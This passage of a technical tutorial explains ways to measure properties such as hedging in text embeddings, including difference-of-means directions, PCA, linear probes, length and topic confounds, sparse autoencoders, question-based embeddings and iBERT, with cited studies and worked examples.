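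The scores for medical urgency had an AUROC of 0.89 for detecting the most urgent queries. For psychological urgency, which ranges from distress to suicidal intent, the AUROC was 0.93. The website's logs contained only two real queries at the highest level of psychological urgency, so the second figure is weak evidence about real patients. Řeháček and colleagues also chose the embedding model and instruction that did best on the real queries in their benchmark, which makes their main results somewhat optimistic. Adding an instruction that described the property raised Qwen3-Embedding-8B's agreement with oncologists on medical urgency from 0.34 to 0.61, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

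Two of their checks would suit the analyst's hedging direction. First, they shuffled the training labels and refitted the direction, and performance fell to chance. Second, they found that changing a query's urgency moved the score 3.7 times as far as paraphrasing the query did for medical urgency, and 6.2 times as far for psychological urgency.

### Principal components and linear probes

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which data vary most. Applied to the differences dᵢ = hᵢ − pᵢ, it can look for the unit vector u with the largest average squared projection:

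(1/N) Σ (u · dᵢ)² = (u · d̄)² + Var(u · dᵢ)

Here d̄ is the average difference and Var is the variance. The first term is large when the pairs differ consistently along u, and the second is large when their differences along u vary. PCA therefore finds hedging only if it outweighs the other differences within pairs. Suppose the differences are (1, 3), (1, −3), (1, 2) and (1, −2). Their average is (1, 0), so the difference of means finds the first axis, where all the pairs agree. PCA chooses the second axis because the average squared projection is 6.5 there and 1 on the first axis.

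PCA doesn't require labels showing which answer in each pair hedges, because reversing dᵢ doesn't change its square. A few labels can then show which end of the resulting direction corresponds to hedging. Standard software first subtracts the average difference, which would remove the consistent difference if the hedged answer always came first, so the analyst should shuffle the order within pairs. PCA can also supply several directions for a property that doesn't fit on one line. *Language-Assisted Feature Transformation for Anomaly Detection* (2025) embeds several descriptions of a concept and keeps several principal axes of the differences between them. The next section covers using PCA to search for directions without first choosing a property.

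A linear probe uses all the labels. The usual version is logistic regression, which estimates the probability that a text hedges:

P(hedged | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(v · x + b)))

Training chooses the vector v and the number b to give the correct labels high probability, usually with a penalty on large values of v. Unlike the difference of means, the probe takes account of how the coordinates vary together. If both groups follow normal distributions with the same covariance matrix Σ, the direction that separates them best is

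v ∝ Σ⁻¹(μ_h − μ_p)

where μ_h and μ_p are the groups' averages. Suppose the averages differ by (1, 0), both coordinates have a standard deviation of 1, and the correlation between them is 0.8. The difference-of-means direction separates the groups by 1 standard deviation and ranks 76% of random pairs correctly. The best direction is proportional to (1, −0.8). It separates the groups by 1.67 standard deviations and ranks 88% correctly, because the second coordinate helps to remove noise from the first.

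However, a linear probe can overfit. In a space with 4,096 coordinates, it can perfectly separate up to 4,097 texts in general position, whatever their labels. Perfect accuracy on 400 training pairs would therefore be uninformative, and the probe must be tested on new topics. The difference of means can't fit the training labels this way, so it is a good first choice when examples are scarce. If a probe does clearly better on new topics, the analyst can use it, though some of its weights may cancel noise instead of representing hedging.

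### The ETHICS experiment

*Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in LLM Embeddings* (Freire, Tan and Emmons, 2023), published by the AI safety research organisation FAR AI, is an early test of whether a single direction in an embedding space tracks human wellbeing. It uses the utilitarianism part of ETHICS, a benchmark of moral judgements. That part contains about 23,000 pairs of short scenarios, and the task is to pick the more pleasant scenario in each pair, so guessing would be right half the time. For example, a new toothbrush with soft bristles is more pleasant than one that hurts the gums.

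In the paired design, a prompt f could contain both scenarios, S and T, as in "S is more pleasant than T". The researchers embedded it in both orders and subtracted:

φ(S, T) = P(H(f(S, T)) − H(f(T, S)))

H gives the embedding, and P standardises the result and projects it onto the first principal component. The two prompts contain the same words, so subtracting one from the other removes most of the information about topic and length and keeps what depends on word order. With a single component, the labels were used only to choose which end meant "more pleasant" and where to place the cut-off.

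The best paired result was 73.7%, with OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002. BERT-large, fine-tuned on the task's training data, had reached 74.6%. Embedding each scenario separately gave at best 68.4%, which seemed to confirm that comparison made the task easier.

Five months later, Freire, Tan and colleagues (2024) revised this account in a technical report, *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in Language Model Embeddings*. They obtained 73.9% accuracy by embedding each scenario separately with no added words. Pairing helped only slightly on average, and they had low confidence that it helped at all. With 300 components instead of one, the best accuracy rose to 81.84%. Other researchers had already reached 88% by prompting GPT-4 directly, so the embeddings were not the best source of these judgements.

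The experiment shows that the embeddings contain easily accessible information about pleasantness. Some of this may be ordinary sentiment, since words such as "soft" and "hurt" often reveal the answer. The choice of data also helped, as Freire and colleagues acknowledge. The scenarios were written to isolate pleasure and pain, so pleasantness was more likely to be a leading component than in ordinary text. The labels reflect what crowdworkers thought a typical American would find pleasant.

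None of this shows that a model values human wellbeing. An embedding model takes no actions, and a generating model could represent pleasantness accurately without trying to bring it about. Evidence about a generating model's values has to come from its behaviour, or from changing its hidden states along a pleasantness direction, which a later section discusses.

### Changes of meaning as rotations

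Averaging differences assumes that a change such as hedging moves every embedding in roughly the same direction. This may fail when embeddings have length 1 and lie on a sphere. On a circle, for example, a 20-degree rotation moves the point (1, 0) by about (−0.06, 0.34) but the point (0, 1) by about (−0.34, −0.06). These two differences are at right angles, although the rotation is the same.

Freenor and Alvarez (2025), in *Mapping Semantic & Syntactic Relationships with Geometric Rotation*, tried to account for this with a method called RISE. For a neutral sentence n and its altered version v, the method computes log_n(v), an arrow that starts at n and gives the direction and length of the shortest path to v along the sphere. A rotation R(n) then moves n to a fixed reference point and turns the arrow with it, so that arrows from different sentences can be averaged:

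p = (1/M) Σ R(nᵢ) log_nᵢ(vᵢ)

M is the number of pairs. The method predicts how the same change would affect a new sentence by turning p back to that sentence's position and following it along the sphere.

Freenor and Alvarez tested negation, conditionality (adding an "if") and politeness in seven languages with three embedding models, using 1,000 generated sentence pairs for each change in each language. The average cosine similarity between the predicted and actual embeddings was 0.788 for negation, 0.780 for conditionality and 0.762 for politeness. Hedging may be more like politeness than the other two, since both depend on context and custom.

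A simpler method that averaged differences on the sphere did about as well as RISE. Both scored 0.97 on pairs that tested English grammar, and on pairs that tested meaning the simpler method scored 0.83 and RISE 0.84. Across languages, the simpler method's scores ranged from 0.72 to 0.91, compared with 0.74 to 0.89 for RISE. The experiment therefore supports consistent directions of change but gives little reason to prefer rotations. High cosines can also be misleading here. A sentence and its negation share most of their words, so their embeddings start out close together, and predicting no change at all could also score well. Freenor and Alvarez conclude that claims of universal geometric operations need substantial qualification.

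### Antonym axes and entangled properties

A cheaper way to define a direction is to use pairs of opposite words. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, built 28 such axes, including kind–cruel and foolish–wise, from ten antonym pairs each:

d = (1/N) Σ (aᵢ⁺ − aᵢ⁻) / |aᵢ⁺ − aᵢ⁻|

Here aᵢ⁺ and aᵢ⁻ are the vectors of two opposite words, and dividing each difference by its length gives every pair equal weight. Kozlowski and colleagues studied the token embedding matrices inside Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5. These matrices hold the tokens' starting vectors, so the findings may not apply to embeddings of whole texts.

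The positions of 301 words along the axes matched survey ratings fairly well in the Gemma models, with correlations between 0.3 and 0.7. The 28 axes also overlapped. Three principal components accounted for 40% to 55% of the variation across them, compared with the 11% expected if the axes were unrelated and equally variable. The first component ran from bad to good, the second roughly from bland to vivid, and the third from calm to active. This resembles a three-part structure that psychologists have found in human ratings since the 1950s.

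Because the axes overlapped, moving the vector for "winter" towards "beautiful" also made the model more likely to describe winter as kind. Such side effects grew in proportion to the cosine similarity between the two axes. In the smallest Gemma model, they averaged about ten percentage points for the most closely aligned pairs of axes.

For measurement, the consequence follows from the dot product. If u and v are two directions of length 1, moving a text by t along u changes its score on v by

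v · (x + tu) − v · x = t cos(u, v)

If the hedging and politeness directions had a cosine of 0.3, an increase of 1 along the hedging direction would raise the politeness score by 0.3 even if the answer became no more polite. The analyst should therefore compute the cosine between each pair of directions she uses. She could remove the overlap by making the directions perpendicular, but this can also remove real associations between the concepts. When Kozlowski and colleagues whitened the space to reduce such overlaps, the average correlation with human ratings fell by about 20%, perhaps because people associate kindness with softness and beauty.

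The same construction works with text encoders. *Do Vision-Language Models Agree on the Affective Qualities of Shape?* (2026) embeds two opposite adjectives and uses the difference as an axis. For hedging, pairs of full answers work better than pairs of words, because an answer can hedge without mentioning caution, or discuss confidence in a hesitant tone.

A small angle between a new direction and a known one isn't enough to name the new direction after the known one. *TOPol* (2025) compared 543 axes with a known sentiment direction and measured sentiment with a separate classifier. The correlation between the angles and the classifier's results was 0.243, so the angle explained less than 6% of the variance in those results. Some axes nearly perpendicular to the sentiment direction still involved large changes in sentiment.

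### Length, topic and format

Hedged answers tend to be longer than plain ones, so a direction that separates the two may partly measure length. Liu and Shu (2026) found a large effect of length on cosine similarity in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*. An earlier study by Liu used average cosine similarity to track discussion on Reddit and found that conservative users' comments became more alike after late 2022. To check this result, Liu and Shu cut 20,000 comments to different lengths. With DeBERTa-v3, an encoder without contrastive training, the average cosine rose from 0.904 at 10 words to 0.968 at 150, an increase eight times the change that the earlier study had attributed to the users.

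Contrastive training didn't reliably solve the problem. Among contrastively trained models, the average cosine rose from 0.452 to 0.612 with BGE but stayed between 0.125 and 0.151 with all-mpnet-base-v2. Longer comments also lay closer to the average direction of all the comments. In BGE, this closeness had a correlation of 0.60 with the logarithm of comment length. A hedging direction computed from pairs of unequal length could easily reflect some of this length effect.

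Liu and Shu's placebo test replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length. It reproduced 81% of the apparent difference between conservative and liberal users. The analyst can run the same test on her two sets of answers, drawing replacements from both sets combined. If the difference in hedging scores remains, length is enough to produce it. To find out whether length inflates the scores or real hedging makes the answers longer, she can add neutral sentences to plain answers. If their scores rise, the direction responds to length. She can then rebuild the direction from pairs of equal length, or compare the two sets only among answers of similar length.

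Equal word counts may not be enough, though. *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) argues that effects usually attributed to length may come from pooling and from changes of meaning within a text. A hedged answer that considers several possibilities contains more distinct ideas than a plain answer of the same length, so the padding should include new material as well as repetition.

Centring the embeddings doesn't remove the effect of text length from scores along a single direction, because it shifts every score by the same amount and leaves the differences between them unchanged. Rescaling the centred vectors to norm 1 does change those differences, and Liu and Shu found that centring and rescaling together can reverse a real effect in measurements of average similarity.

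Topic is a confound when a property occurs more often in some subjects than in others. Řeháček and colleagues had this problem with a third property, how sensitive a query's subject is. They couldn't write pairs on the same topic, because a question about dying and one about parking differ in topic by definition. Instead, they compared most of the sensitive queries with the average of all the administrative ones. Topic explained 81% of the variance in the resulting scores, compared with 12% of the variance in the medical urgency scores and 22% in the psychological urgency scores. The direction mainly separated clinical queries from administrative ones. A trained probe raised agreement with the oncologists only from 0.49 to 0.58, and a small neural network did no better.

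Format can be harder to match in answers that already exist. If the new version uses more bullet points, the analyst can label each answer's format and remove that information from the embeddings. Fan, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium Is Not the Message*, did this for the source and language of documents with a method called LEACE. It looks for the matrix P that changes the embeddings x as little as possible while removing all covariance with the confound c:

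minimise E|Px − x|² subject to Cov(Px, c) = 0

E is the average over texts. After this change, no linear classifier can predict the confound better than one that always gives the same answer. In one search across languages, the share of documents whose nearest neighbour was the correct match rose from 0.18 to 0.83. Older methods removed a single direction, but later researchers could often still recover the information.

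LEACE removes only the confounds that the analyst has labelled, and it can alter the property she wants to measure if that property is correlated with a confound. If nearly all the hedged answers in her data have bullet points, removing the format will also remove much of the hedging. She would then do better to write new pairs in which plain answers have bullet points as often as hedged ones do.

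## Building a space whose axes have names

A direction computed from labelled examples measures one property, and the analyst has to think of that property first. If the new version of her model had also started using more sailing metaphors, a hedging direction would not reveal it. She could find unexpected changes more easily in a space where every coordinate has a name. An answer might then have 0.8 for medical advice, 0.5 for hedging, 0.3 for bullet points and zero for everything else.

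Researchers have built spaces with named axes by splitting existing embeddings into many sparse parts, by answering a fixed list of yes/no questions about each text, and by training embedding models to store different properties in different parts of the vector.

### More properties than coordinates

An embedding with 1,536 coordinates can have at most 1,536 directions at right angles, but texts can differ in far more ways. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks represent the extra properties with directions that overlap slightly. The overlap does little harm if each text has only a few of the properties.

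Take two coordinates and three properties whose directions are 120 degrees apart:

medicine = (1, 0), law = (−0.5, 0.87), cooking = (−0.5, −0.87)

A purely medical text at (2, 0) has dot products of 2, −1 and −1 with these directions, so only its score for medicine is positive, as it should be. A text that combines all three subjects equally is at (0, 0), the same point as a text about none of them.

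Spaces with more dimensions have room for many more overlapping directions. The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√d, or about 0.026 for d = 1,536. Suppose a text has 16 properties, each with strength 1. Its dot product with the direction of a property it has is about 1, while its dot product with the direction of a property it lacks is typically about √16 × 0.026 ≈ 0.10 away from zero. If the text had 1,000 properties, that second figure would rise to about 0.8, and the scores would be unreliable.

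Coordinate 417 probably has no meaning of its own, because rotating the space changes every coordinate without changing the distances between texts. Even the best choice of 1,536 axes would be too few, because superposition lets a model represent more features than it has dimensions.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites an embedding x with d coordinates as a longer vector h with n entries, nearly all of them zero. It then rebuilds the embedding from h:

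h = TopK(Wₑx + bₑ)

x̂ = W_d h + b_d

The encoder matrix Wₑ gives each of the n latents a score, and bₑ shifts the scores. TopK keeps the k largest scores and sets the rest to zero. The decoder matrix W_d has one column for each latent, and that column is the latent's direction in the embedding space. If dᵢ is the direction of latent i, the rebuilt embedding is therefore a short sum:

x̂ = b_d + Σ hᵢdᵢ

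In the two-dimensional example, let the encoder and decoder both use the three directions above, with no shifts and k = 1. A text at (2, 0.4) scores 2.00 for medicine, −0.65 for law and −1.35 for cooking. TopK keeps only the 2.00, and the decoder gives x̂ = (2, 0). The SAE therefore represents the text only as medical and loses the 0.4 in the second coordinate.

Training adjusts both matrices to reduce the loss

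L = (1/d)|x − x̂|² + αL_aux

The first term is the reconstruction error, which is 0.16/2 = 0.08 in the example. The second term deals with dead latents, which are no longer active for any text and so receive no training. It uses the highest-scoring dead latents to compute a reconstruction ê of the remaining error e = x − x̂, and adds |e − ê|² to the loss with a small weight α. This can make dead latents active again. Older SAEs had no TopK step and instead penalised the sum of the activations, which also made the active latents' values too small.

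Sparsity singles out particular axes. Rotating the latents (2, 0) by 45 degrees would give (1.41, 1.41), which needs two active latents instead of one. Researchers hope that people will be able to name the directions that rebuild many texts from a few pieces, but the loss doesn't measure meaning, so they have to check this after training.

### An SAE for scientific abstracts

O'Neill, Wu and colleagues were among the first to train SAEs on text embeddings, in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). They used OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small to embed the abstracts of 272,000 astronomy papers and 153,000 computer science papers, and trained separate SAEs for each field. The three main sizes had 3,072 latents with 16 active per abstract, 6,144 with 32 active, and 9,216 with 64 active. No latent was dead at the end of training.

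The SAEs' reconstruction error fell in proportion to n^(−α), where n is the number of latents and α is between 0.12 and 0.18 (a different α from the weight in the loss). Doubling the number of latents thus reduced the error by only 8% to 12%. Many latents represented scientific topics, from broad to very narrow. Others responded to how an abstract was written, which matters to the analyst as much as its topic. One of these responded to humorous writing and another to critiques of scientific theories.

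Labelling thousands of latents by hand was impractical, so O'Neill and colleagues used two language models. GPT-4o received the five abstracts that activated a latent most strongly, along with some random abstracts for which the latent was inactive, and wrote a label. The smaller GPT-4o-mini then received the label and six other abstracts, one at a time, three of which activated the latent. For each abstract, it rated its confidence that the latent was active from −1 to 1. The label's score was the correlation between these ratings and whether the latent was actually active.

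The median correlation was between 0.65 and 0.71 for computer science, depending on the SAE, and between 0.85 and 0.98 for astronomy. Labels were more accurate for SAEs with fewer latents and fewer active at once, probably because their latents stood for broader topics that are easier to recognise.

These medians are well above zero, but the score for any one latent is uncertain. With six abstracts, random guesses would give correlations with a standard deviation of about 0.45. Overly broad labels can also score well. If a latent responds only to the atmospheres of exoplanets, the label "exoplanets" would still separate its abstracts from most random astronomy abstracts. A stricter test would include abstracts about other aspects of exoplanets. Running the same procedure on random directions would also give a useful comparison.

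### Families of latents and steered search

Some latents in the same SAE form what O'Neill and colleagues call a feature family, with a broad parent and several narrower children. To find families, they counted how often each pair of latents was active for the same abstract and divided by how often one of them was active overall. They then linked the pairs with the highest ratios, without allowing loops, and pointed each link from the more frequent latent to the rarer one.

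The median family had between five and seven members. In astronomy, by the team's measure, child latents activated with their parent about 7 to 12 times as often as with one another, which fits a topic with separate subtopics. In computer science, the ratio was 1.2 to 3.5, so the hierarchy was much less clear. Between 23% and 41% of latents belonged to a family with a reliable label.

The team also used latents to change search results. Changing latent i from hᵢ to hᵢ′ and decoding has the same effect on an embedding as adding a multiple of the latent's direction:

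x′ = x + (hᵢ′ − hᵢ)dᵢ

For 50 real search queries in each field, one active latent was set to zero and an unrelated one was raised. A language model compared the top ten papers before and after the change and chose from five options which topics had gained or lost importance. As a baseline, another language model rewrote the query's text to produce the same change.

Editing the latents worked better than rewriting the query. When the changed query had a cosine similarity of 0.75 with the original, editing gave about 20% higher accuracy than rewriting. The experiment used only latents with very accurate labels, so the result reflects the best latents. Editing whole families of latents beat rewriting only when the aim was to make a topic less important.

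In a search engine, an analyst sees the effect of an edit only through the ranking. The analyst can read the edited embedding directly by using a second network, such as vec2text, to turn it back into sentences. O'Neill and colleagues point to a project from the same year that altered text this way with SAE edits. In one demonstration, raising a latent for nautical terms turned a passage about software for clearer thinking into one about ships and their crews. Another edit turned English into rough French.

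Simply adding a latent's direction often changed other wording too, because the directions overlap. A more careful method searches for an embedding x′ that, when the SAE encodes it again, has the desired value for the chosen latent and the original values h* for the others:

minimise |h(x′) − h*|²

Here h* already includes the desired change. This preserved more of the original sentence, although the examples were hand-picked. The decoding network produces the edited sentence, so the sentence is evidence about what the embedding represents, not about what a generating model would have written.

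### Splitting the tokens before pooling

An SAE on finished embeddings cannot show which words a latent came from. Tehenan, Natarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Decomposition of Sentence Representations*, therefore split the token vectors instead. They wrote each token vector x_t as a sum of a few directions, or atoms, from a shared dictionary. Mean pooling then averages the weights of the atoms:

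x_t = Σ z_{t,k} d_k, s = Σ z̄_k d_k

Here z_{t,k} is the weight of atom k for token t, z̄_k is its average over all the tokens, and s is the pooled vector. The contribution of atom k to the pooled vector is

a_k = z̄_k (d_k · s)

If the atoms reconstruct the tokens exactly, these contributions add up to s · s, the squared length of the pooled vector. Suppose s is three times one atom plus a second atom, and the two atoms have length 1 and are at right angles. Their contributions are 9 and 1, so the first atom accounts for 90% of the squared length.

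Unlike an ordinary SAE, this dictionary is trained with a loss that includes a term for predicting each token's part of speech and grammatical role from the atoms. Training therefore favours atoms that match those categories, which makes them easier to name. The team used 20,000 English sentences from the Brown corpus and examined the small embedding model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 in most detail. In a dictionary of 64 atoms, one was active mainly for adjectives that modify a noun and another mainly for numerals.

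Nouns, verbs and proper nouns contributed most to the pooled vectors, and punctuation contributed little. The atom for numerals also had little influence, which may help explain why embeddings are poor at separating "5 mg" from "50 mg". These named axes are grammatical. To get an atom for hedging, the analyst would have to label the tokens that express it, but hedging can depend on a whole sentence.

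### Asking yes/no questions

Another approach is to choose the names of the axes first. In *Crafting Interpretable Embeddings by Asking LLMs Questions*, Benara, Singh and colleagues (2024) introduced embeddings in which each axis is a yes/no question, and a language model answers it for each text with a 1 or 0. Building the space means choosing questions instead of training weights. They used these embeddings to predict fMRI recordings of brain activity in people listening to or reading language. The embeddings predicted this activity significantly better than an established interpretable method and needed very few questions.

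The cosine similarity of two such vectors is easy to explain. If the answers are yes to p questions for one text, q for the other and r for both, then

cos = r / √(pq)

With p = 9, q = 4 and r = 3, the similarity is 3/6 = 0.5, and the three shared questions are all that the texts have in common in this space.

The analyst can include the questions she cares about, such as "Does the answer advise the reader to consult a professional?", but finding a general-purpose list is harder. Oda and colleagues describe a 2025 method, CQG-MBQA, that groups a large collection of texts by their ordinary embeddings. It then shows a language model texts from one group and from others, and asks for questions whose answer is yes only for the first group.

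Asking a language model 13,914 questions about each of 20,000 answers would be expensive, because it would take 278 million responses. CQG-MBQA instead predicts the responses from ordinary embeddings, as Oda and colleagues' system does. Their system trains each question's small network on 100 texts, so the language model gives about 1.4 million responses in total, however many texts the analyst later describes. Benara and colleagues also found that a cheaper model could approximate the language model's responses well.

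### Accuracy against reading effort

A list of 13,914 questions is too long to read, and even the questions with a shared yes answer can be many. Oda and colleagues arranged the questions in four levels, from broad to narrow. They divided 6.8 million texts into 40 groups, then repeatedly split each group into five, and generated questions at every level. They scored each question by the share of yes answers for sample texts from its own group minus the share for texts from other groups. When two questions were near-duplicates, they kept the one with the higher score.

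They then linked each narrow question to a broader one that it implies. In one example, a search query and a passage about low blood pressure shared four narrow questions. Two were about education or explaining a concept, and two were about health or clinical settings. A reader could replace these four with two broader questions, one about improving understanding and one about the body.

Here are the average scores on three types of MTEB task, from 0 to 100:

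| Space | Questions | Semantic similarity | Clustering | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (broadest) | At most 400 | 66.9 | 26.3 | 6.4 |
| Level 2 | 861 | 74.3 | 32.6 | 16.7 |
| Level 3 | 3,462 | 78.8 | 36.9 | 27.3 |
| Level 4 (narrowest) | 13,914 | 79.3 | 38.0 | 31.6 |
| CQG-MBQA, rerun by the team | 16,419 | 79.3 | 38.2 | 30.9 |
| AnglE, an ordinary embedding model | – | 85.9 | 42.1 | 56.2 |

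Going from level 3 to level 4 quadruples the number of questions but adds only half a point on semantic similarity. Oda and colleagues consider level 3 the best balance between accuracy and reading effort. They measured effort by counting the shared yes answers a person would have to read. Replacing narrow questions with broader ones reduced this count without changing the embeddings. They did not time any readers, and they acknowledge that a fuller human evaluation is needed.

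A reader who sees only the broad question could also believe something about the text that the narrow answer does not support. For many pairs of levels, a separate language model classified more than 67% of narrow questions as implying the broader ones, so up to a third might not.

Retrieval performance drops the most when embeddings are converted to named axes. Even BM25, an old keyword method, scored 43.2, well above any set of questions. Thousands of general questions may show that two passages are both about blood pressure without capturing the detail that makes one of them the right answer. This loss may be acceptable when describing broad differences between two versions of a model.

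The small network also cannot predict answers well when the ordinary embedding barely represents a property, however clear the question is. Rare properties are especially difficult. Suppose 100 of 10,000 texts contain a threat, and the network correctly answers yes for 90 of them but also answers yes for 5% of the rest. That adds 495 false positives, so only about 15% of its yes answers are right. The analyst should have a language model or a person check a sample of the yes answers before relying on a coordinate's name.

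### Reserving parts of the vector

A developer can also train an embedding model so that different parts of its vectors represent different properties. Oda and colleagues describe an early example, S3BERT (Opitz and Frank, 2022), which ties parts of a sentence embedding to measures of how similar two sentences' abstract meaning representations are. These representations are graphs that record who does what to whom, along with details such as negation.

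Splitting a vector into blocks also splits the similarity score. Suppose the first coordinate represents negation and the second represents everything else. The vectors (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, 0.8) have length 1 and a cosine of −0.36 + 0.64 = 0.28. The texts agree on everything else, but their difference in negation lowers the score.

The designer names each block, so the analyst knows in advance what it should measure. Tehenan and colleagues object that someone has to design the measures and retrofit the model to them, which involves subjective choices. Measures based on meaning graphs also work better for statements than for tone. The analyst could reserve a block for hedging only if she could score hedging in many training texts, and in that case the labelled direction from the previous section would take less work.

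*iBERT* reserves parts without deciding what they are for. Anand, Alshomary and McKeown (2025), in *iBERT*, gave every token eight vectors, called senses. The network combines them using weights that depend on the context, and pooling produces one vector for the text. In the simplest version, the embedding is a sum of eight vectors, one for each sense:

s = s₁ + s₂ + … + s₈

Each of these vectors has the full number of coordinates, so a sense is a separate term in a sum rather than a block of coordinates, and it can be removed by leaving it out of the sum. The team first trained the network to predict hidden words in about 750 billion tokens of web text, then used contrastive training on short texts that differed in style. They named the senses afterwards by checking which styles activated each one most.

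On a test of 45 kinds of style, iBERT scored up to 38.9%, compared with 30.6% for an ordinary BERT trained on the same data. To test the senses, the team removed one at a time and measured how much closer texts with a style moved to the average text with the opposite style. A large reduction means that the sense held much of what separated the two. These are some of the results, numbering the senses from 0 as the team did:

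| Sense | Main styles | Reduction for these styles | Reduction for other styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Lower case, misspellings | 65.7% | −4.3% |
| 1 | Capitals, text emojis, word length | 58.0% | 15.2% |
| 2 | Humour, sarcasm, metaphor, offence | 40.4% | −2.2% |
| 5 | Passive voice, contractions | 26.1% | 8.7% |
| 7 | Use of articles and similar words, certainty | 7.0% | −2.6% |

Visible features of the text separated cleanly, and humour and sarcasm separated fairly well. Certainty, the style closest to hedging, did not separate well. Removing its sense reduced the distance by only 7%, so most of the information about it must be in the other senses.

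The training data mattered as much as the design. When Anand and colleagues trained on texts grouped by author instead of by style, iBERT's score on a test of opposite styles fell from about 92% to 8%, while ordinary BERT's fell to 27.5%. Using eight separate vectors is therefore not enough to make them represent eight separate properties. The training texts also had a median length of only about 20 tokens, so the results may not apply to full answers.

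### Latents that split, absorb one another or miss cases

SAEs have attracted more criticism than the other methods, partly because researchers have used them widely on hidden states. One objection is that an SAE has no single correct number of latents. A latent in a small SAE often splits into several narrower ones in a larger SAE. O'Neill and colleagues compared the directions in their SAEs of different sizes. Some directions recurred almost unchanged, some covered part of a broader latent's meaning, and some had no close match in the smaller SAE. A list of latents is therefore one possible inventory of the properties in a set of texts, and its level of detail depends on n and k.

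Absorption is a more serious problem for measurement. Every text about algebra is also about mathematics, so an SAE can free one of its k active latents by including the mathematics direction in the algebra latent instead of activating a separate mathematics latent. The mathematics latent then does not activate for algebra texts, even though its label still seems right for every text that does activate it.

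Suppose medical disclaimers absorb a hedging latent in this way, and the analyst counts how many of 10,000 answers activate it:

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that hedge | 3,000 | 3,300 |
| Of these, medical disclaimers | 500 | 1,200 |
| Answers that activate the hedging latent | 2,500 | 2,100 |

Hedging has risen by 10%, but the latent's count has fallen by 16%. Adding the counts for related latents would correct this if she knew which ones to add. Feature families might not help, because they depend on latents being active together, which complete absorption prevents.

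Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how often latents fail to activate on relevant text. They studied SAEs trained on the hidden states of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model. For each latent, they gave a language model 15 passages that activated the latent, without a label, and had the model write ten similar passages. A latent's sensitivity is the share of the new passages that activate it.

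Most latents did well, but of the 1,347 whose labels scored at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less. In a blind test, people judged 79% of the new passages that failed to activate a latent to be indistinguishable from its original examples, compared with 83% of the passages that did activate it. The failures therefore came from the latents rather than the passages. Average sensitivity was also lower in larger SAEs. The team could test only about a fifth of the latents it sampled, leaving out those that were rare or needed a long context, so the share of unreliable latents may be higher.

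The same sparsity applies to SAEs trained on text embeddings, so absorption is likely there too, although its frequency could differ. The analyst can run Tian and colleagues' test on any latent she plans to report, with one request to a language model and ten new embeddings.

An SAE also depends on its training texts. One trained on astronomy abstracts would probably lack a latent for apologies. O'Neill and colleagues note that their SAEs cover narrow fields, and estimate that general text would need at least two to three times as many latents. In their smallest SAE, each latent was active for one abstract in 192 on average, or about 800 of the computer science abstracts. At that rate, the analyst's 20,000 answers would give about 104 examples per latent, and far fewer for rare properties. She would do better to train the SAE on a larger collection of similar answers and then apply it to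 her own.

### Comparison with plain baselines

If SAE latents are a good list of the properties a network represents, they should make those properties easier to detect. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 classification datasets, using hidden states from Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each dataset, they first used validation data to choose the best of five ordinary methods, including logistic regression. They then added classifiers based on SAE latents to the options and checked whether the results on new data improved.

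Including SAE-based classifiers made the average result slightly worse, and one was selected for 14 of the 113 datasets. The team also tried very few training examples, unequal classes and deliberately wrong labels, where a list of ready-made concepts ought to help most, and found no consistent benefit. When they combined information from all the tokens in a text, SAEs at first seemed to win on 19.6% of 60 datasets, but this fell to 8.7% when they compared SAEs with a better ordinary method that also used all the tokens.

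Two latents show why names need checking. One detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUROC of 0.99, but this fell to 0.64 when the team translated the texts into French, and the latent never activated on the French phrase. Another separated Italian places from others with an AUROC of 0.989, but its automatic label described names of researchers and scientific authors.

These results are strong evidence against using an SAE to measure a property that the analyst can already define. For hedging, she has labelled pairs, so she can use the difference of means or a linear probe, which takes less compute and is probably at least as accurate. The results are weaker evidence against using an SAE to discover properties, because a classifier needs labels from the start. Kantamneni and colleagues do not reject SAEs altogether. They describe their work as one data point and note that latents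 can reveal several independent properties where an ordinary classifier gives only one overall direction.

In a dataset of human and ChatGPT texts, a latent for punctuation separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.82. This led the team to notice that the ChatGPT texts more often ended with a full stop and the human ones with a space. Logistic regression could have revealed the same flaw, since it also responded most strongly to punctuation when applied to other texts. In another dataset, of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, about a quarter of the labels disagreed with the majority vote of three language models. On those sentences, a single latent agreed with the vote more often than logistic regression did, perhaps because one latent has little capacity to learn wrong labels.

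The analyst could therefore use an SAE to list suspected changes, then test each one on new answers with a method that doesn't depend on the SAE. She can train the SAE on embeddings or use an existing one for a reader model's hidden states, which the next section covers. If she has specific concerns, yes/no questions describe the answers more directly. In the table below, fidelity means both how much of the original embedding the named axes preserve and how well the axes match their names.

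| Method | Cost | Coverage | Fidelity | Who chooses the axes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on embeddings | A large set of embeddings, then several language-model requests per latent | Whatever recurs in the training texts, including surprises | Measurable reconstruction error; labels can be wrong and latents can miss cases | Training, within limits set by n and k; a language model names them afterwards |
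| Dictionary for token vectors | Labels for every training token | Labelled categories, mainly grammar so far | Shows what survives mean pooling; depends on how well the atoms rebuild the tokens | The researcher's labels, in part |
| Yes/no questions | About 100 language-model answers per question with small networks, or one per question and text without them | Only what the questions cover | Clear names, but predicted answers can be wrong; large losses in retrieval | The analyst, or a language model that writes the questions |
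| Reserved parts (S3BERT) | Adapting an embedding model and designing measures | A short list of properties | Depends on how well the measures capture the named properties | The designer |
| Separate senses (iBERT) | Training an embedding model from scratch | Eight broad groups of styles | Good for spelling and capitals, poor for certainty | Training; researchers name them afterwards |

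## Comparing large sets of model outputs

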